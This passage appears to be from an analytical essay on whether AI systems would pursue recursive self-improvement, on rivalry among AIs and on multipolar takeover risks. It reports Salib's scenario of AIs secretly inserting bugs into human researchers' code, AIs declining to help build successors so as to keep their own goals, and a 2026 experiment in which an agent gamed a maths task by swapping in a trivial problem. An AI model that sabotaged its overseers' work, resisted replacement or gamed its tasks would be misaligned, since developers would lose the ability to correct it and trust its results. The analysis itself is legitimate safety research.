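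Joshua Gans examined an AI's incentives to improve itself in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with narrower goals, such as accumulating power. Salib finds that assumption debatable and tries to do without it. In his account, an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor (giving it the intended goals).

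| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improving, recognising danger, aligning | Improves, then stops until it can align a successor |
| Improving, aligning, recognising danger | Improves without stopping |
| Recognising danger, improving, aligning | Waits until it can align a successor |
| Recognising danger, aligning, improving | Waits until it can do both |
| Aligning, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

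Salib considers the third row by far the most likely, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. The period of merely good AI would then last until alignment was solved, however strong the research loop was.

So far there is little sign of this reluctance. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so it plays a large part in building the models that will replace it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train a language model from scratch. The AI did so without further help, and tried all kinds of changes when he asked it to improve the result. But the new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, so it posed little threat. Today's AIs may have no lasting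 aims to protect, or may mainly aim to do what people ask. Salib's argument concerns AIs that pursue their own goals, so the willing help of today's AIs is only weak evidence against it.

The argument also has a large gap, because an AI could make its software run on less hardware without changing what the software does, and then run more copies of itself. Salib answers that copies might compete if each cared only about its own achievements, and that a large group can behave in ways none of its members wants. Both are possible, but an AI would have much less to fear from an exact copy than from a different, smarter AI. The growth equation needs only this kind of efficiency gain. Even a cautious AI might therefore take part in what Ord calls a labour explosion, and refuse only to build something smarter than itself.

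### When rivalry overrides reluctance

An AI that would rather wait may still build a successor if it expects a rival to build one first. Suppose it believes that whoever builds the first more capable AI decides the future, and that its own successor would have a 30 percent chance of keeping its goals. If it has no rivals, it should wait until it can improve those odds. If it thinks there is more than a 70 percent chance that a rival will go ahead, waiting leaves it with less than a 30 percent chance of getting what it wants, so it should build. In general, it should build when a rival is more likely to go ahead than its own successor is to have the wrong goals.

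This is a stag hunt, a problem of trust, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each AI would prefer to wait if it were confident that the others would. Salib suggests that AI development may be a stag hunt. People disagree about their own choice to start recursive self-improvement. At a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, Conitzer heard it described as a prisoner's dilemma and heard others reject that description.

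Salib expects AIs to coordinate better than people do. They might be able to inspect each other's plans or predict the behaviour of an exact copy, and at first there would be very few of them to persuade. He imagines them secretly obstructing human researchers, for example by adding bugs to the researchers' code, so that people could not build a dangerous successor either.

That advantage shrinks as the number of AIs grows. If each of ten AIs independently had a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten did would be only 35 percent. One AI that didn't care about preserving its goals, or didn't understand the danger, would be enough to start the process. A company in a close race would also try to retrain or replace a model that refused to help with research, so the models still in use would tend to be those willing to help. Competition therefore seems likely to overcome this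 restraint, unless the reluctant AIs are already powerful enough to stop both their rivals and their developers.

### A lasting population of AIs

Several AIs could also coexist for a long time without any of them winning, partly because the weaker ones can combine against the strongest, as players often do in strategy games. An AI that could defeat any single rival might still lose to five of them together. This balance lasts only if the others notice the threat in time and the leader does not grow too fast.

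Size may also be less of a handicap for AIs than it was for empires. Large human organisations suffer from slow communication and from members who pursue their own interests. The copies that make up an AI could exchange information far faster than people can talk, and might have fewer conflicting interests. If so, one of the usual limits on a growing power would be weaker, and its rivals would need to form a coalition sooner.

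A population of AIs could be safer for people than a single dominant one. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that central control could fix one set of values permanently and create a single point of failure. It also argues that one organisation would probably test its AI less thoroughly than a field of competitors would. If an early AI turned out badly, people could learn from it before building the next. Other AIs could also help contain one that broke the rules, as long as attack was not much easier than defence. The essay accepts that many AIs would also bring dangers, including wider access to biological and cyber weapons and repeated takeover attempts.

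Competition might also change the population of AI systems over time. Suppose a tenth of the superintelligences share human values, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example in *The Polarity Problem*. If they spend some of their resources on helping people, and so grow 10 percent less than the others in each round of expansion, their share of the population would fall from 10 percent to about 1 percent after 23 rounds. At three months a round, that would take less than six years.

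The calculation assumes that kindness only puts an AI at a disadvantage. While people still own the hardware and choose which AIs to run, an AI that serves them well should get more resources. An AI that cared about people could also grow as fast as the others first and be generous later. But neither defence is reliable once AIs control most of the resources and keep competing indefinitely.

People could lose control in such a world without any AI making a bid for power. Racing companies have reason to let AIs design machines, manage investments and decide which other AIs to trust, because waiting for human approval slows them down. Andrew Critch described in 2021 how this could end in what he calls multipolar failure. In his story, companies automate their management and trade more and more with each other. The companies become extremely productive and gradually use up resources that people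 need to live, and people no longer understand them well enough to stop them.

Critch's story is an argument about incentives, and there is evidence only for its beginning. Companies have handed a lot of programming to AI, but people still own those companies and courts can still shut them down. For the story to come true, owners, customers and governments would all have to fail to act while they still could. Competition makes that more likely, because a company or country that insists on human approval may fall behind one that doesn't.

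### Superhuman ability from many systems

Rival AIs might also produce an intelligence explosion together. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AIs, and to resemble the growth of a city rather than one enormous mind improving itself.

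The experimental evidence from Evans and colleagues comes from inside individual models. When the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work through a hard problem, they produce something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Evans and colleagues tested the effect of this debate by deliberately strengthening it, and they report that it helps to explain the models' accuracy. Models rewarded only for correct answers also began to reason this way without being told to. This is good evidence that argument helps a model reason, but it doesn't show that a society of separate AIs would be far more intelligent than its members, and the historical comparison can't show that either.

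Genewein and colleagues treat groups of AIs as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. To count as superintelligence, a group would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It might meet that standard by dividing up the work, as a research institution does, or by trading services in a market. An AI manager could in principle talk directly to every member of a huge organisation, which would then need fewer layers of management.

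This route matters for the length of the intermediate period because no individual AI needs to become much better than a person. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If individual AIs stopped improving at human level but that growth continued, a developer able to run a million of them could run a billion three years later. The world could then have merely good AIs and superhuman organisations at the same time.

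Groups of AIs might also improve themselves through what Genewein and colleagues call cooperative self-improvement. Specialists work more efficiently, which frees resources for more AIs and further specialisation. Human societies grew more capable in this way. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming, even with the same books. But today's groups of AIs gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial, because the members are usually the same model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much such similar AIs can add to each other's abilities. If variety matters a great deal, rival developers with different models could contribute abilities that a single developer running copies of one model could not.

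Separate AIs also may not compete at all, since groups of agents within a single developer have already coordinated in ways they weren't instructed to. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents working on the same task objected to the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. A single experiment can't establish how more capable AIs would behave, but it suggests that alliances among them need not follow the boundaries between the companies that built them.
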